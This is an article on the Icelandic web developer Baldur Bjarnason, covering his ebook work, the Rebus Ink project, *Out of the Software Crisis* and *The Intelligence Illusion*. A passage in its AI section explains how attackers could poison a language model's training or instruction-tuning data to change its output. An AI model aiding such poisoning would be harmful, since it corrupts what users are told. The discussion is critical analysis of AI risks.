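# Baldur Bjarnason: web developer, publishing technologist and critic of generative AI

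## Interactive media, ebooks and the Rebus Foundation, 2000 to 2021

Baldur Bjarnason is an Icelandic web developer and writer who works in Hveragerði, a small town in the south of the country. He is known mainly for two self-published books, *Out of the Software Crisis* (2022), about why software projects fail, and *The Intelligence Illusion* (2023), about the risks of generative AI for businesses, and for the essays about AI on his website. Before writing these, he spent about twenty years in and around digital publishing. He studied interactive media in Britain, earned a PhD with a thesis whose core argument he now calls incorrect, made ebooks for a publisher, and took part in a Canadian non-profit's long attempt to build a better reading tool for scholars.

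Some terms recur throughout his work. Interactive media are on-screen works that respond to the user, such as multimedia discs, websites, apps and games. EPUB is an open file format for ebooks that uses the same technologies as web pages, so web developers can also make ebooks. A generative model is a program that trains on large collections of text, images or sound and produces new material of the same kind. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants, are generative models for text and code, and diffusion models are a common kind for images. Systems thinking means explaining results by how the parts of an organisation or process affect one another, rather than by any single part. "Software crisis" is a term from the late 1960s for the gap between the promised and actual results of software projects, and Bjarnason applies it to today's software industry.

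Most of what is on record about his career comes from Bjarnason himself, who is a fairly harsh witness against his younger self.

### Comics, CD-ROMs and a PhD

Bjarnason came to the web through comics. In *Interview with Baldur Bjarnason on writing, AI and media*, which appeared on Substack in about 2025, he recalls building a website about comics, submitting it to search engines and waking the next morning to emails from strangers who liked it. Around 1999 he chose a riskier career on the web over one in traditional media, and went to Britain to study interactive media. He had no formal education in computer science, but learned to program because he thought nobody could use the web properly as a medium without understanding the technology underneath. Few people around him cared about the technology, so photographers and actors he knew started asking him for websites.

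One of Bjarnason's first jobs in interactive media was making CD-ROM catalogues for shipping and insurance companies, which he describes in *Lessons in interactivity*, an essay from his years in Bristol, as "even less fun than it sounds". He built them in Director, a multimedia authoring program he remembers as powerful, ahead of its time and unreliable.

He writes in the same essay that a central prediction of his PhD was that print books would first move onto screens more or less unchanged. Interactive fiction would then grow out of those ebooks, keeping the qualities of the book while adding what a computer can do.

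This was a sensible bet in the early 2000s. The dot-com crash had just happened, and the market for CD-ROMs had collapsed too. Games were the only immersive interactive works with a mass audience. Websites were simple, and Flash, the browser plug-in for animation, had not yet become a serious programming platform. Director could do what the medium needed, but discs cost too much to manufacture and distribute, and its files were mostly too big to send over the internet. Books already had readers who loved them, and if interactive work could not find an audience by itself, it would need to arrive inside something familiar. Bjarnason remembers most people at conferences believing that interactive media was a revolutionary new form about to take off any day, but he was sceptical.

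So the prediction depended on interactive media staying weak, but they improved. By the time of *Lessons in interactivity*, Bjarnason was "pretty sure" that he had been wrong. People were buying playful apps and visiting rich websites every day. Interactive ebooks were new to that market, cost more, ran on a less capable platform, and came from publishers that often could not build a tolerable website.

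The tools were also poor. Ebooks offered almost no control over visual design and locked up the reader's annotations, and Apple had crippled the web technology inside its iBooks app, in his view deliberately. New formats might help, but he expected them to arrive late and with sparse documentation. Meanwhile, the people who could have made good interactive books had other platforms to work on. At i-docs, a Bristol conference on interactive documentary, he asked attendees what they thought of ebooks as a platform, and their answers ranged from polite disinterest to outright dismissal. Documentary makers wanted to spur people into action, and the web gave them a community to do it with. Apps let them use modern hardware, experiment and sometimes sell enough to pay for the next project.

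Bjarnason mostly uses the conference on interactive documentary as evidence of where the talent had gone, and it is decent evidence of that. Everyone there had already chosen the web or apps, so it is a poor guide to what readers want.

He had also changed his mind about the purpose of interactive media. As a student he had resented its playfulness and hoped for deeper, more immersive stories. Reading John Dewey, the American philosopher of education, convinced him that play is the point, because if people learn what they do, a medium in which they act can teach more deeply than one in which they sit still. His friend and collaborator Tom Abba went further and proposed giving up the word "book" for such work, because like "horseless carriage" it ties people to an outmoded way of thinking. Bjarnason thought Abba might well be right.

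The essay is undated, but about 2012 is a fair guess. Bjarnason places the thinking behind his PhD ten years earlier, a couple of years after the dot-com crash, and looks ahead to the arrival of EPUB 3 and KF8, Amazon's counterpart for the Kindle.

About fourteen years later, Bjarnason gave a less comfortable account in *The old world of tech is dying and the new cannot be born* (2026), which lists a few moments that changed how he saw the world. In one, he realised both that the core argument of his thesis was "simply incorrect" and that it would pass easily, because he knew who was likely to judge it and the theory would play to their biases. He could keep the incorrect argument and get the degree, or write what he believed and almost certainly not finish. He chose the degree, and writes that he still does not know whether that was right and is "certainly not proud of it".

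The two accounts do not quite agree. In the earlier essay the market proves him wrong, apparently afterwards, while in the later one he knows he is wrong before he has finished. He also describes his opinion in the earlier essay as a minority one, which is hard to reconcile with examiners biased in its favour, unless the examiners were unlike the people he met at conferences. The natural reading is that the core argument was the prediction about ebooks, but he may mean two different claims, since in 2026 he does not say what the core argument was, and the prediction was only "one of the cornerstones".

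The thesis would settle this, but it is hard to trace because he doesn't name the university, the title or the year in either essay. He had the doctorate by the end of 2009, when Borders closed its British shops, because he mentions spending much of the afternoon before his graduation in the chain's Bristol branch.

### Studio Tendra and Unbound

Most of Bjarnason's early web development work disappeared as his employers rebranded, went bankrupt or dropped the products he had worked on, according to *Baldur's Stuff*, the biography on his publishing blog Studio Tendra. This was partly why he tried publishing, where every month he had something new to point to as his own. From April 2013 he was responsible for most of the ebooks at Unbound, a British publisher that funds its books through advance pledges from readers. He wrote software to speed up ebook production, and from 2014 he also occasionally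 typeset print editions, using tools that turn web-style documents into printed pages. He spoke at industry conferences, including Books in Browsers and Tools of Change Frankfurt.

On his blog, Bjarnason applied the lesson of his PhD to the "enhanced ebooks" that large publishers were then selling, which were novels with added videos, maps and slideshows. In the series of posts around *Choose your structural grammar*, he explained why he expected them to fail. He argued that publishers had borrowed the idea from DVD extras, which work for films because a film has a crew, stars and dozens of unused scenes, and the extras add to an existing spectacle. A novel is written by one person alone over years, and its readers want to be absorbed in it, so a video of the author talking distracts them. The video is also marketing, but only people who have already bought the book can see it. He told publishers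 to put such material on the website instead.

From this he concluded, contrary to most publishers' instincts, that a book that works beautifully in print is the worst candidate for a digital remake, because expectations are high and little is left to improve. Better candidates are books that people find useful but that have always been a little awkward in print.

He advised publishers to plan the digital edition before the print one, and to bring in a developer at the start and treat them as a co-author. Alternatively, they could package the text and images of a non-fiction title as a kit and license it to outside developers, who would make something new for a different audience. He did not think most publishers could build good digital teams in-house, because a few new hires would not change what the organisation valued and would be miserable until they quit. This explanation blames the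 organisation rather than anyone in it, which is already systems thinking, though he does not use the term there.

*Choose your structural grammar* is Bjarnason's draft chapter for a book with Abba, and their *This is not a book* has a chapter of the same name. The draft gives a different history of how new forms arise. Bjarnason argues that long prose stories existed for about a thousand years, but poets told most long stories because verse is easy to memorise and pass on by voice. The novel, unlike poetry, needed print, so it took over only after printing had spread, and even then slowly. On this account, a form thrives when the means of distribution suits it, which largely undermines the idea that interactive fiction would inherit the book's place.

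He then divides digital storytelling into games and hypermedia. All digital media run on loops in which the user acts and the device responds. In a game, the meaning lies in the loop itself, and one loop builds on another, as when each level demands harder actions than the last. In hypermedia, which means linked pages, posts and most apps, the meaning lies in where the action takes the reader. Following a link has no meaning in itself, but a link from a person's name to a medical dictionary's entry on restless leg syndrome can be very funny. The distinction is useful to someone deciding what to make, but it is loose as a theory, because it is hard to think of an example that would count against it. Bjarnason counts Facebook, every website and even ordinary ebooks as hypertext, jokes that hypermedia loves everybody "possibly a little bit too much", and allows that a work can be both a game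 and hypermedia.

### Rebus and the scholarly reader

The Rebus Foundation is a Canadian non-profit, established in Montréal in April 2016 to promote open publishing, meaning books and textbooks that anyone may read, copy and adapt. Its reading project was funded by grants from the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation, an American funder of the arts and humanities. The first grant, awarded in December 2016, was $75,500 for twelve months, according to the Mellon Foundation's grant listing, *The Rebus Foundation* (2016). When the Rebus Foundation (2017) announced the award, it rounded the sum to $75,000 and promised to research and prototype a web-based reading system for scholars.

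Bjarnason is the fifth of six authors on the resulting report, *An Open Approach to Scholarly Reading and Knowledge Management* (McGuire, Anthony and colleagues, 2018). The team asked whether the open web's technologies and business models could improve how scholars access and work with monographs (book-length academic studies), and who would pay for a tool that did this.

The team first built a prototype based on its own hunches, a personal library in the browser. Cover images were sized by page count so that longer books looked thicker, and "stacks" grouped books by research project. Users could read and search existing annotations but could not yet make new ones. The team then interviewed twenty-two people, about a third each from publishing, libraries and scholarship, and ended every interview with a demonstration. An online survey of thirty-five questions drew 104 responses.

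This was limited evidence on which to base a product. Six of the seven scholars worked or studied at universities in Montréal, and Rebus distributed the survey through its own newsletters and social media. Every university press interviewed showed interest in working with Rebus, but a press could express interest during a friendly demonstration without committing to anything. Several findings went against the team's expectations, and these deserve more trust.

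The standard format for digital monographs turned out to be PDF, which fixes each page as it would look in print, and not EPUB, as the team had assumed. Presses saw no reason to pay for conversion to EPUB when it would not sell more copies to libraries. The scholars preferred PDF too, because they could search it and carry it around, and one disliked how other formats replaced page numbers with their own locations. McGuire and colleagues suspected that readers could not see the advantages of EPUB partly because the software for reading it was so limited. If so, better software would change their minds, but not if scholars want fixed pages because they cite them. A librarian was similarly unsure whether people preferred print "because paper is amazing" or because the digital tools were not good enough. The interviews could not separate the two explanations, and Rebus was in effect betting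 that the tools were the problem.

The report also has some bearing on a forecast in *Lessons in interactivity* that apps and websites would dominate non-fiction within a few years. About five years later, presses still earned 70 to 90 percent of their monograph revenue from print. Bjarnason had made an exception for fields that really need long-form text, which probably includes monographs, so this does not refute him. It does show that there was a large exception, although he had written that he could not think what those fields might be.

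The scholars described collecting scans, photographs of archive pages, articles and single chapters, marking them up with their own systems of colours and symbols, and writing as they went along. No two had the same method. The team had planned the project around monographs, but found that the scholars hardly distinguished them from other material. A useful tool would have to hold a scholar's entire collection, in every format, without imposing a way of working. Librarians complained most about digital rights management (DRM), the software locks that stop readers copying, printing or keeping a text.

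The team proposed to release the software as open source and sell libraries a hosted version. Libraries already got reading platforms "free" from their ebook suppliers, so Rebus would seek money from their budgets for software tools rather than their book budgets.

The Rebus Foundation then received a larger sum from the Mellon Foundation, whose *The Rebus Foundation* (2018) lists $873,000 over two years from May 2018. The money was to fund a tool that would let users read, take notes, cite and organise their collections in one place, according to the Rebus Foundation's *Rebus launches development of an open reading initiative* (2018). The tool became Rebus Ink, and the Rebus Foundation explains in *Why Rebus Ink is called Rebus Ink* that the name refers to the link between reading and writing that the scholars had insisted on. A first test version came out one spring on a development site,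 and the foundation warned in its *product update* that anything users uploaded there might vanish at any time.

In September 2020 Mellon awarded another $762,000 over two years, bringing the total to about $1.7 million. By then Rebus Ink had grown from a reader for monographs into a "centralized hub" for large collections of written and audiovisual material. In *Rebus Ink Awarded $762,000 from The Mellon Foundation* (2020), the Rebus Foundation said it would hire a product manager and a business development manager and explore ways to make the tool viable in the long term. A sustainable business model had been a central goal of the research in 2017, and the foundation was still looking for one nearly four years after the first grant.

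It seems not to have found it. The Rebus Foundation's *About Us* now describes a registered charity that offers consulting and professional development in open education, and does not mention Rebus Ink. There is no obvious public notice that Rebus Ink ended. It is unclear why it stopped or how many scholars used it.

Bjarnason's own role is unclear. His name is on the report, and in March 2020 Bjarnason (2020) posted a short note on his website asking for academics willing to give Rebus an hour-long remote interview about their needs. So he worked on the project at the beginning and was at least helping with its research two years after the report. Neither source gives his job title or credits him with any particular piece of the software.

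An unsigned appendix to the 2018 report sounds much like Bjarnason, though the resemblance is only suggestive. It covers Rebus's work in the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), one of the bodies that set technical standards for the web, on a format that would let publishers put whole books directly online. The Rebus participants saw themselves as a counterweight to traditional publishers, whose particular needs had, in their view, kept EPUB from spreading beyond a small market. They cared more about getting a format that people would implement than about getting the W3C's approval. Bjarnason, who counted EPUB among his specialities, had made much the same complaint in *Lessons in interactivity*, where he described platforms held back by what the industry considers special about books.

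### Freelance work

By the time of the interview in about 2025, Bjarnason had been a freelance consultant, mostly in web development, for just over five years, so he started around 2020, while Rebus Ink was still under way. He remembers finishing a project with a Canadian non-profit when he heard the first announcement of GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant that turned his attention to generative models. He does not name the non-profit, but Rebus fits the description. GitHub announced Copilot in June 2021, nine months into the last Mellon grant, so if the project was Rebus Ink, he finished his part well before the grant was due to end.

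Bjarnason's consulting drew largely on the research training from his PhD. When a company needed its app to handle PDFs, he would study the internals of the format until he knew enough to help, and he became a specialist in EPUB in a similar way. Much of this work was for non-profits in publishing and education that depended on research grants. He says their projects "rarely end up being anything" and regards the low success rate as part of the nature of research. That view is fair for a $75,000 study, but most people would expect more from a product with a business development manager.

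Bjarnason has since had less work. He finds projects through people he knows, but most of his contacts in the technology industry have lost their jobs or face budget cuts, and some now compete with him for freelance work. Most of the non-profits are in funding crises that threaten their existence. Development still pays well when he gets a project, but writing has become the steadier income, though it generally pays less. He told the interviewer that he might learn another programming language or move to the media business, but had not decided.

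## "Out of the Software Crisis" (2022) and publishing on his own

In his first non-fiction book, *Out of the Software Crisis*, Bjarnason explained why so many of the projects he had worked on had failed. It came out in 2022 as an ebook of about 35,000 words. Shortly before the release, he wrote in a post titled *I wrote a book* that technology had not caused the poor state of software and could not fix it. He meant the book for whole teams, including managers and designers who cannot program.

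In *Out of the Software Crisis*, Bjarnason begins with a project with realistic deadlines and sound technology, where everyone follows best practice. The software still arrives late and full of bugs, and its users hate it. He argues that good people and good tools are not enough if nothing connects their work. For example, a design team can produce designs that managers love while nobody finds out whether users can work with them.

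This is systems thinking, which he takes from management theory and especially from W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught manufacturers to control quality. Deming's rule that the system governs 95 percent of performance appears in Bjarnason's *Software Crisis 2.0*, an undated essay from about 2021 that he partly reused in the book. A system in this sense has stocks, which build up, such as working code or unfixed bugs, and flows, which add to or drain the stocks. A process such as a weekly review is a feedback loop that gives people the information they need to adjust the flows. Two teams can therefore get opposite results from the same process if only one team's information reaches someone who can act on it.

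A new tool or method leaves most of these connections unchanged. It often seems to help at first. In a passage that the web designer Jim Nielsen quoted in his *Book Notes*, Bjarnason attributes this to the change itself, which forces people to pay attention to what they are doing. The benefit disappears once they get used to the tool.

Bjarnason argues that some tools do harm. The book's longest chapter covers web frameworks, the ready-made code on which programmers build applications. Many frameworks were developed alongside a single product, so that product's team dealt with the complexity gradually, but a team that adopts the mature framework has to deal with all of it from the first day. He advises teams to start with something simple that works, and to stop doing things that damage a functioning team. He doesn't expect companies that ignore this advice to suffer from competition, because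 investors' money and near-monopoly profits keep bad software on the market for years.

### The crisis of 1968 and the present one

In 1968 NATO's Science Committee brought together about fifty programmers, scientists and industry leaders at Garmisch in Germany. Programmers were finding that costs and errors grew much faster than program size, according to Times Higher Education's *Trailblazers tell tale of global conquest* (2003), and the conference named the new discipline "software engineering". In *Software Crisis 2.0*, Bjarnason describes the next three decades as a slow recovery that produced the Mac and the web. The Agile Manifesto of 2001, which called for building software in short cycles and adapting along the way, should then have spread good practice to everyone. Twenty years later, he writes, nobody can plausibly claim that software is still improving.

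The recovery is doubtful. In the middle of it, *Software's Chronic Crisis* (Gibbs, 1994) reported that the average project overran its schedule by half, and that about three quarters of large systems either did not work as intended or went unused. In *Great apps are rare*, the book's introduction, Bjarnason himself rejects the idea of a golden age, comparing admiration for old software to admiring a classic building while forgetting that it is a "condemned deathtrap". This looks more like one long crisis than two, and "crisis" is an odd word for something that has lasted more than fifty years.

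His main evidence for the present crisis is the Chaos Report, a long-running survey of software projects by the Standish Group, a research firm. From 2015 the firm counted a project as successful only if it came in on time and on budget with a satisfactory result. "Challenged" projects delivered something but missed at least one of these. *Software Crisis 2.0* reproduces the 2015 results by size:

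| Project size | Successful | Challenged | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| Moderate | 24% | 64% | 12% |
| Medium | 12% | 62% | 26% |
| Large | 11% | 59% | 30% |
| Grand | 6% | 51% | 43% |

On the book's website, Bjarnason uses such figures to claim that 60 to 90 percent of software projects fail. That is too strong. He counts every challenged project as a failure, but only 19 percent of projects in the 2015 survey failed outright. The 90 percent figure comes from a sentence about larger companies in the 1995 report. Those companies finished only 9 percent of their projects on time and on budget, compared with an average of about 16 percent for all companies. He concedes that the survey probably does not represent the industry, but says without evidence that the rest of the industry is "almost certainly much worse".

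He also argues that cutting work into small pieces does not get rid of the 90 percent. Agile teams work in sprints, usually of two weeks, but the software and its problems carry over from one sprint to the next, so a long series of small projects is really one large project. The arithmetic partly supports him. If five small projects each have a 61 percent chance of success, independently of one another, all five succeed about 8 percent of the time, which is close to the rate for large projects. But this calculation counts the whole series as a failure if even one release is late. If only outright failures count, all five projects avoid failure about 70 percent of the time.

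### Turnover, tests and design

The Chaos figures do little to explain why projects fail. The book's best explanation concerns staff turnover and comes from the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, or "theory", of how the program solves the problem, rather than the program itself. Bjarnason opens his chapter *Programming as theory-building* with a passage in which Naur writes that a program dies when the team holding its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and giving useful results, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

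Bjarnason compares such a program to a garden, whose gardeners gradually learn how the plants affect one another. Written documentation does not replace people who already have the theory. It is useful mainly to them, as a "mnemonic for what you already know", a phrase that Nielsen quotes in *"Out of the Software Crisis": Gardening*. In November 2022 Bjarnason (2022) called constant churn in a team "the death knell for a software project".

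Independent evidence supports at least part of this. *'Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering' by Robert Glass* (2017), a review of the veteran software engineer's book, gives his estimates that maintenance takes 60 percent of software costs on average and that about 30 percent of maintenance time goes on understanding the existing product. Together, these estimates imply that nearly a fifth of software costs goes on recovering what somebody once knew. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) studied high-technology start-ups and found that when leaders changed their model of employment, more staff left, and the departures hurt the firms. They studied companies rather than code, so lost knowledge of a program is only one possible reason for the harm.

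Bjarnason's argument is weak where he applies Naur's ideas to staff turnover. Naur describes a team that dissolves, while Bjarnason mostly worries about people leaving a few at a time. A team of ten that loses one member a year can teach each newcomer the theory of the program, and Naur allows that a new team can rebuild that theory even after the program has died. So the damage from turnover should depend heavily on how fast people leave.

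Bjarnason's case for automated tests is more unusual. He thinks their business purpose is to keep code from losing value as everything around it changes. A unit test, for example, runs one small part of a program and checks the result. Tests protect the code's value by catching any unexpected variation, and he counts unexpected improvements as no better than bugs. Most programmers would say that tests exist to catch bugs, and Google's engineering handbook puts preventing bugs first and productivity second.

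In an invented example, a ferry company's booking program rounds every fare to the nearest ten krónur, so 1,994 becomes 1,990. A programmer sees this as an error and makes the fares exact. But the accounting program still matches payments to bookings by the rounded amount, so it starts sending reminders to passengers who have already paid. A test that checked for 1,990 would have failed within seconds of the change, and the programmer would have looked for whatever depended on the rounding.

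The same example shows a drawback of tests. If the company decides to stop rounding fares, the test fails although nothing has broken, and somebody has to rewrite it. *The High Cost of Free Testing* (2026), which first appeared on the payments company Block's blog, argues that most tests fail when code changes as intended and never catch a bug. Coding agents have made this worse because they can write a full suite in seconds, so effort no longer limits the number of tests. A test that fails after a change is the useful warning Bjarnason describes if other code relies on the behaviour, and otherwise the extra work this critic describes. His argument is therefore strong for the points where parts of a program meet and weaker for their inner workings.

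Bjarnason wants code to vary as little as possible but design to vary a great deal. He writes that decoration is the least important thing design does for software. Design is mainly valuable, in his view, for trying out ideas about what users need, because the first idea is always wrong in some substantial way. Taste can't replace this experimentation. In *Programming is a Pop Culture*, he observes that the looks designers and programmers each prefer do badly in tests with real users.

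Asking users is not enough either, because they forget the workarounds they use every day, tend to recite the manual, and are unreliable about whether they would pay. He recommends watching them work, and cites the usability specialist Jared Spool's claim that designs improve in direct correlation with the hours a team spends exposed to users, but gives no figures. He also distrusts A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions to different users and keeps the one that performs better. Such a test can show which of two buttons works better, but not that nobody needs the page. Deming called this sort of adjustment "tampering", which means treating a fault of the whole system as a one-off error.

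To leave room for such experiments, Bjarnason suggests that a team treat novelty as a limited resource and use it for design, while building with old, familiar technology. He takes the idea from Nintendo, which has made inventive consoles from well-established parts.

### The case for better tools

In the Chaos Report, the success rate of software projects rose from about 16 percent in 1995 to 36 percent in 2015 by the older definition, which ignored whether the result was satisfactory. That rise could support the view that better tools have helped. Bjarnason replies that delivering what a manager ordered is not the same as delivering something useful, and the stricter definition, which requires a satisfactory result, lowers the 2015 figure to 29 percent. But he has no 1995 figure by that definition, so he cannot show that usefulness failed to improve as well.

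Tools can also make projects smaller. If a ready-made payment service saves a team six months of work, a medium project may become a small one, and the success rates for those sizes in the table above are 12 and 61 percent. Small projects may succeed partly because they tackle easier problems, in which case the real gain would be smaller. But Bjarnason says that teams are very bad at reducing scope, and a tool that does it for them would address one of the main causes of failure he identifies. Automated tests are tools too. He would presumably answer that they help only where managers allow time for them, which is reasonable, but it leaves much less disagreement than his slogans suggest.

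His evidence for the system itself is mostly experience and management classics. For example, he writes that every English-language organisation he has encountered was fundamentally authoritarian, and that he has seen a few egalitarian Nordic ones. These observations cover only the places he happened to know. He does not compare similar teams that worked under different systems. Without such a comparison, the thesis is hard to refute, because any tool that helps can be explained as one that the system allowed to work.

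In *Software Crisis 2.0* he calls his remedies "just guesses", guarantees he is wrong about a lot, and admits he has never had the chance to put them all into practice. The book is more convincing about how companies wreck effective teams than about how little tools matter.

### Reception

The practitioners who wrote about the book mostly liked it. Nolan Lawson, a web developer, said it had challenged his view of software development in a few places, and Nielsen enjoyed it enough to publish several posts of excerpts. James Harton called it "basically a book full of hot takes", as a compliment. Most of these comments come from short posts on the social network Mastodon, which Bjarnason collected in *The response to Out of the Software Crisis has been amazing* and on the book's website. One recommendation there is from a reader who had so far read only the free extract on unit tests.

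Substantial critical reviews are hard to find, but two of the favorable comments include useful criticism. Jennifer Jiang found the book a good introduction to systems thinking but less of a guide, although Bjarnason sells it as a guide to fixing projects. Orta Therox, who strongly recommended it, recalled that roughly half of the big projects in his own career had succeeded, which is only one developer's memory but far above the 6 to 12 percent figure.

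### Selling books without a publisher

Bjarnason's first self-published books were fantasy novellas, which he wrote while working in British publishing. When he asked friends in the industry for feedback, they said the typography was quite nice. He explains in the *Interview with Baldur Bjarnason on writing, AI and media* that this is "utterly devastating" coming from British people, and he took the novellas off sale.

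He thinks self-publishing suits specialised business books better. A trade publisher reaches more readers but pays the author much less per copy, and needs a book with broad appeal. In his view, only narrow, specialised writing has a value to a business that a reader can measure in money saved or earned, and trade publishers would water such a book down while academic publishers would make it inaccessible. The argument is sensible, though none of the praise on his site includes such a figure.

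He also admits that the method works only because he does most of the production himself. If he had paid for typesetting, cover design or line editing, the books would not have been financially viable, so he cannot recommend self-publishing to most new authors. He gives no sales figures, but if paying for that work would have used up the profits, the books have probably not sold in the tens of thousands.

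Bjarnason advertises the book through free writing. Many chapters work as separate essays, so he posts extracts on his website and in a free newsletter, whose subscribers also get three bonus essays, according to *A Weekly (at least) Newsletter on Software Development*. The ebook cost $35 at launch and now costs €35 including tax, with refunds for up to a year. In *(Released!) Out of the Software Crisis*, he also offered company licences, from $75 for five people to $500 for 120, or about $4 per person.

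The print edition was more trouble to sell. Bjarnason (2023), in *Pre-order the hard-cover print edition of Out of the Software Crisis*, announced a hardcover for that November at $50, $10 off the regular price. Copies shipped from the United States or Britain, so buyers elsewhere risked customs charges. He left the ebook out of the deal to avoid complicating the sales tax. He sold the hardcover through Shopify and PayPal, noting unhappily that he "had no other option". It now costs €45.

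Bjarnason's paid membership has done badly. *Become a member of Out of the Software Crisis* offers his ebooks and exclusive essays from €6 a month. The goal is €600 a month, but at one point there were only two members, paying €12 a month in total. Readers may see little reason to subscribe because he gives away so much of his writing.

Besides this book and *The Intelligence Illusion*, he has published two minor titles: *I am Uncluttered (Yellow)*, about web development, and *Bad Writing and Other Essays*, which collects twenty-five years of his writing on digital change. At Easter 2026 he sold all four together for €49, with an 80-page preview of his next book, *The Magic Toy Factory*. The new book is meant to continue his account of management theory from a more humanistic angle. Bjarnason (2026) wrote in *A massive Easter sale and a preview of my next book* that he hoped to release it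 later that year. The preview cost €29 by itself, and its buyers will get the finished book free.

*The Magic Toy Factory* does not appear to have been published by early December 2026, though a self-published book can come out with little notice. Six weeks after announcing it, Bjarnason wrote that his understanding of how the software industry works was now "historical", because the industry had depended on American dominance, which he believes is over. He did not say whether this had changed his plans for the book.

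## "The Intelligence Illusion" and the turn to AI

Bjarnason had not planned another book so soon after *Out of the Software Crisis*. He had followed AI from a distance since about 2000, when he worked in multimedia, close to the games industry, and became interested in programs that generate media. In *Have I hardened against LLMs?* (2026), he recalls trying to know "enough to be dangerous". When GitHub announced Copilot, he was already studying the state of machine learning for a project and had some ideas for using machine learning to help programmers find bugs. He knew the technology had unsolved problems and wanted to see whether GitHub had solved them.

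He decided that it had not. He had hoped for help with debugging, but Copilot mainly helped people write more code. In the *Interview with Baldur Bjarnason on writing, AI and media* he blames the myth of the "10x engineer", who writes code incredibly fast without worrying about the design or the user. The objection comes from his first book, which argues that writing code faster does not help a team that is building the wrong thing. Image generators also disappointed him. He found the older ones interesting because they made mistakes no human would make, but the newer diffusion models produced pictures that looked like generic street photography.

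His accounts differ on when he began seriously researching AI. In the interview, he traces it to Copilot in 2021. In *Why I wrote The Intelligence Illusion*, he says ChatGPT, released in late 2022, caught his interest. Copilot probably prompted the reading, and ChatGPT probably led him to turn it into a book. Some of his notes were three years old by then, but he did most of the writing in about two months.

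### The case in the first edition

On 28 April 2023, Bjarnason announced *The Intelligence Illusion: A practical guide to the business risks of Generative AI*, an ebook of about 30,000 words. He wanted a neutral tone, and a volunteer editor repeatedly struck out unreferenced claims. He made his parents read it and quizzed them afterwards. He later released fifteen summary cards, which he first sold for $9.99 and now offers free online.

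Bjarnason bases much of his case on one description of how LLMs work. In this description, a model records how tokens (words, syllables and punctuation marks) are distributed across a huge collection of writing, and generates text that fits that distribution and the user's prompt. On the card *Hallucinations*, he concludes that all output is fabricated, and that true statements appear only as a side effect of the facts in the training data. He writes that OpenAI corrects falsehoods one by one, which works for common misconceptions but cannot keep up with the endless supply of rarer ones.

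This explains why a model can be wrong, but not how often. A process that gets facts right as a side effect might still get them right nearly always, and only measurement can show whether it does. Bjarnason's answer, in his 2023 post *The polarisation of AI discourse serves nobody except power*, is that relying on a tool is risky even where it is fine 99 percent of the time. His claim on the card that larger models hallucinate more "in all problem domains" is bolder, because it does not follow from the mechanism and a single good counterexample would refute it.

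He explains unpredictable results the same way. On the card *Language Models*, he writes that a model "reasons" only by replaying and combining written records of reasoning. This works while the prompt resembles those records, but can fail when somebody rewords the question. A company that tests a chatbot with its own questions may therefore learn little about how the chatbot will handle customers' wording.

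The security argument concerns poisoning, which means planting text in a model's training data to change its output. People who manipulate search rankings already have the skills and the motive. OpenAI did not disclose how it vetted its data, so Bjarnason thought it "entirely possible" that someone had been poisoning ChatGPT for months. The security specialist Bruce Schneier quoted this passage in *On the Poisoning of LLMs* (2023) and called the essay interesting, though he did not name its author. The passage gives a good reason for distrust but no evidence of an actual attack. In a note on *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Bjarnason soon added that attackers can also poison a model later, when developers train it to follow instructions.

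Attackers can also sometimes extract personal details from a model, and developers have no mature way to remove them. In *Additions to my book, The Intelligence Illusion*, Bjarnason warns that pasting confidential text into ChatGPT is effectively leaking it. He notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on unauthorised personal data, so a business could lose a tool it depends on because someone else broke the rules.

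Copilot also poses a legal risk because GitHub trained it partly on code under the GPL. This licence generally requires anyone who distributes a program containing such code to release the whole program on the same terms. According to the card *Code Generation*, GitHub's safeguards stop working if Copilot changes the copied code even slightly, but the legal problem remains.

### Code, and research nobody can check

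Bjarnason was more hopeful about programming than about any other use of generative AI. In the free chapter *AI code copilots are backwards-facing tools in a novelty-seeking industry*, he writes that language models could "revolutionise programming", because code is more consistent than ordinary language and fabricated code often fails as soon as it is run. He thought tools that modify or convert existing code carried almost no risk.

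Bjarnason worried about tools that suggest new code. People tend to trust a computer over their own judgement (automation bias) and to fix on the first answer they see (anchoring bias). He argues that these biases lead programmers to accept the first suggestion that causes no error. The suggestion therefore has to be better than what they would have written themselves, because people also miss faults in code they did not write. But the model was trained on a lot of average code, much of it old, and it will produce an answer even when the idea behind the request is bad. The likely result is a larger program that nobody fully understands and that costs more to maintain.

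Bjarnason's point about unfamiliar code is strong, and it fits what Naur wrote about programmers' theories of their programs. His point about average code is weaker, because model developers can select better examples or train a model further on code that passes tests, so average material need not give average results. His remark that the tools "never push back against bad ideas" describes how they behaved in early 2023, which their makers could change.

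Bjarnason complains that AI vendors announce research results but withhold the data needed to check them. In an extract on the page for *The Intelligence Illusion*, he writes that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, seemed to owe its exam results mostly to contamination, meaning that the training data already contained the test material. Outsiders can find signs of this, for instance by comparing a model's results on old and new questions. But without access to the training data, they can't easily confirm his suggestion that contamination explains most of the performance.

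Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, agreed with the criticism as it applied to corporate research. But he replied that much of the actual work came from scientists with open data and reproducible results, some of whom worked down the hall from him. Bjarnason's references partly support Downes. For example, to show that Copilot produces insecure code, he cites studies by Hammond Pearce and Neil Perry and their colleagues, who tested assistants without needing the vendors' data. Outsiders could not check how a model was made, but they could test its behavior, which matters more to a business deciding whether to buy it.

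Bjarnason calls machine learning in general "fantastic" and does not mean his criticism as an attack on it. Whenever he edits a photograph in Lightroom, he uses tools like the one that finds and masks the sky. But he calls generative models "unreliable, error-prone, and volatile". At the time of the interview, the only one he used was OpenAI's Whisper, for video captions, and some of its transcripts were gibberish. By 2026 he was advising people against Whisper and recommending rival transcription models.

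The distinction between generative AI and other machine learning is less clear than it looks. Generative models are a kind of machine learning, and the photographer's advantage is partly that anyone can see at a glance whether a mask fits the sky. On the front page of the cards, *Generative AI*, Bjarnason illustrates the harm of believing vendors with a Dutch system for spotting benefits fraud, which ruined thousands of lives, and an American system for detecting sepsis that did not work. Both are good examples of trusting a machine too much, but they made predictions rather than generating content, so they belong to the kind of machine learning he praises.

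### The sceptical believer

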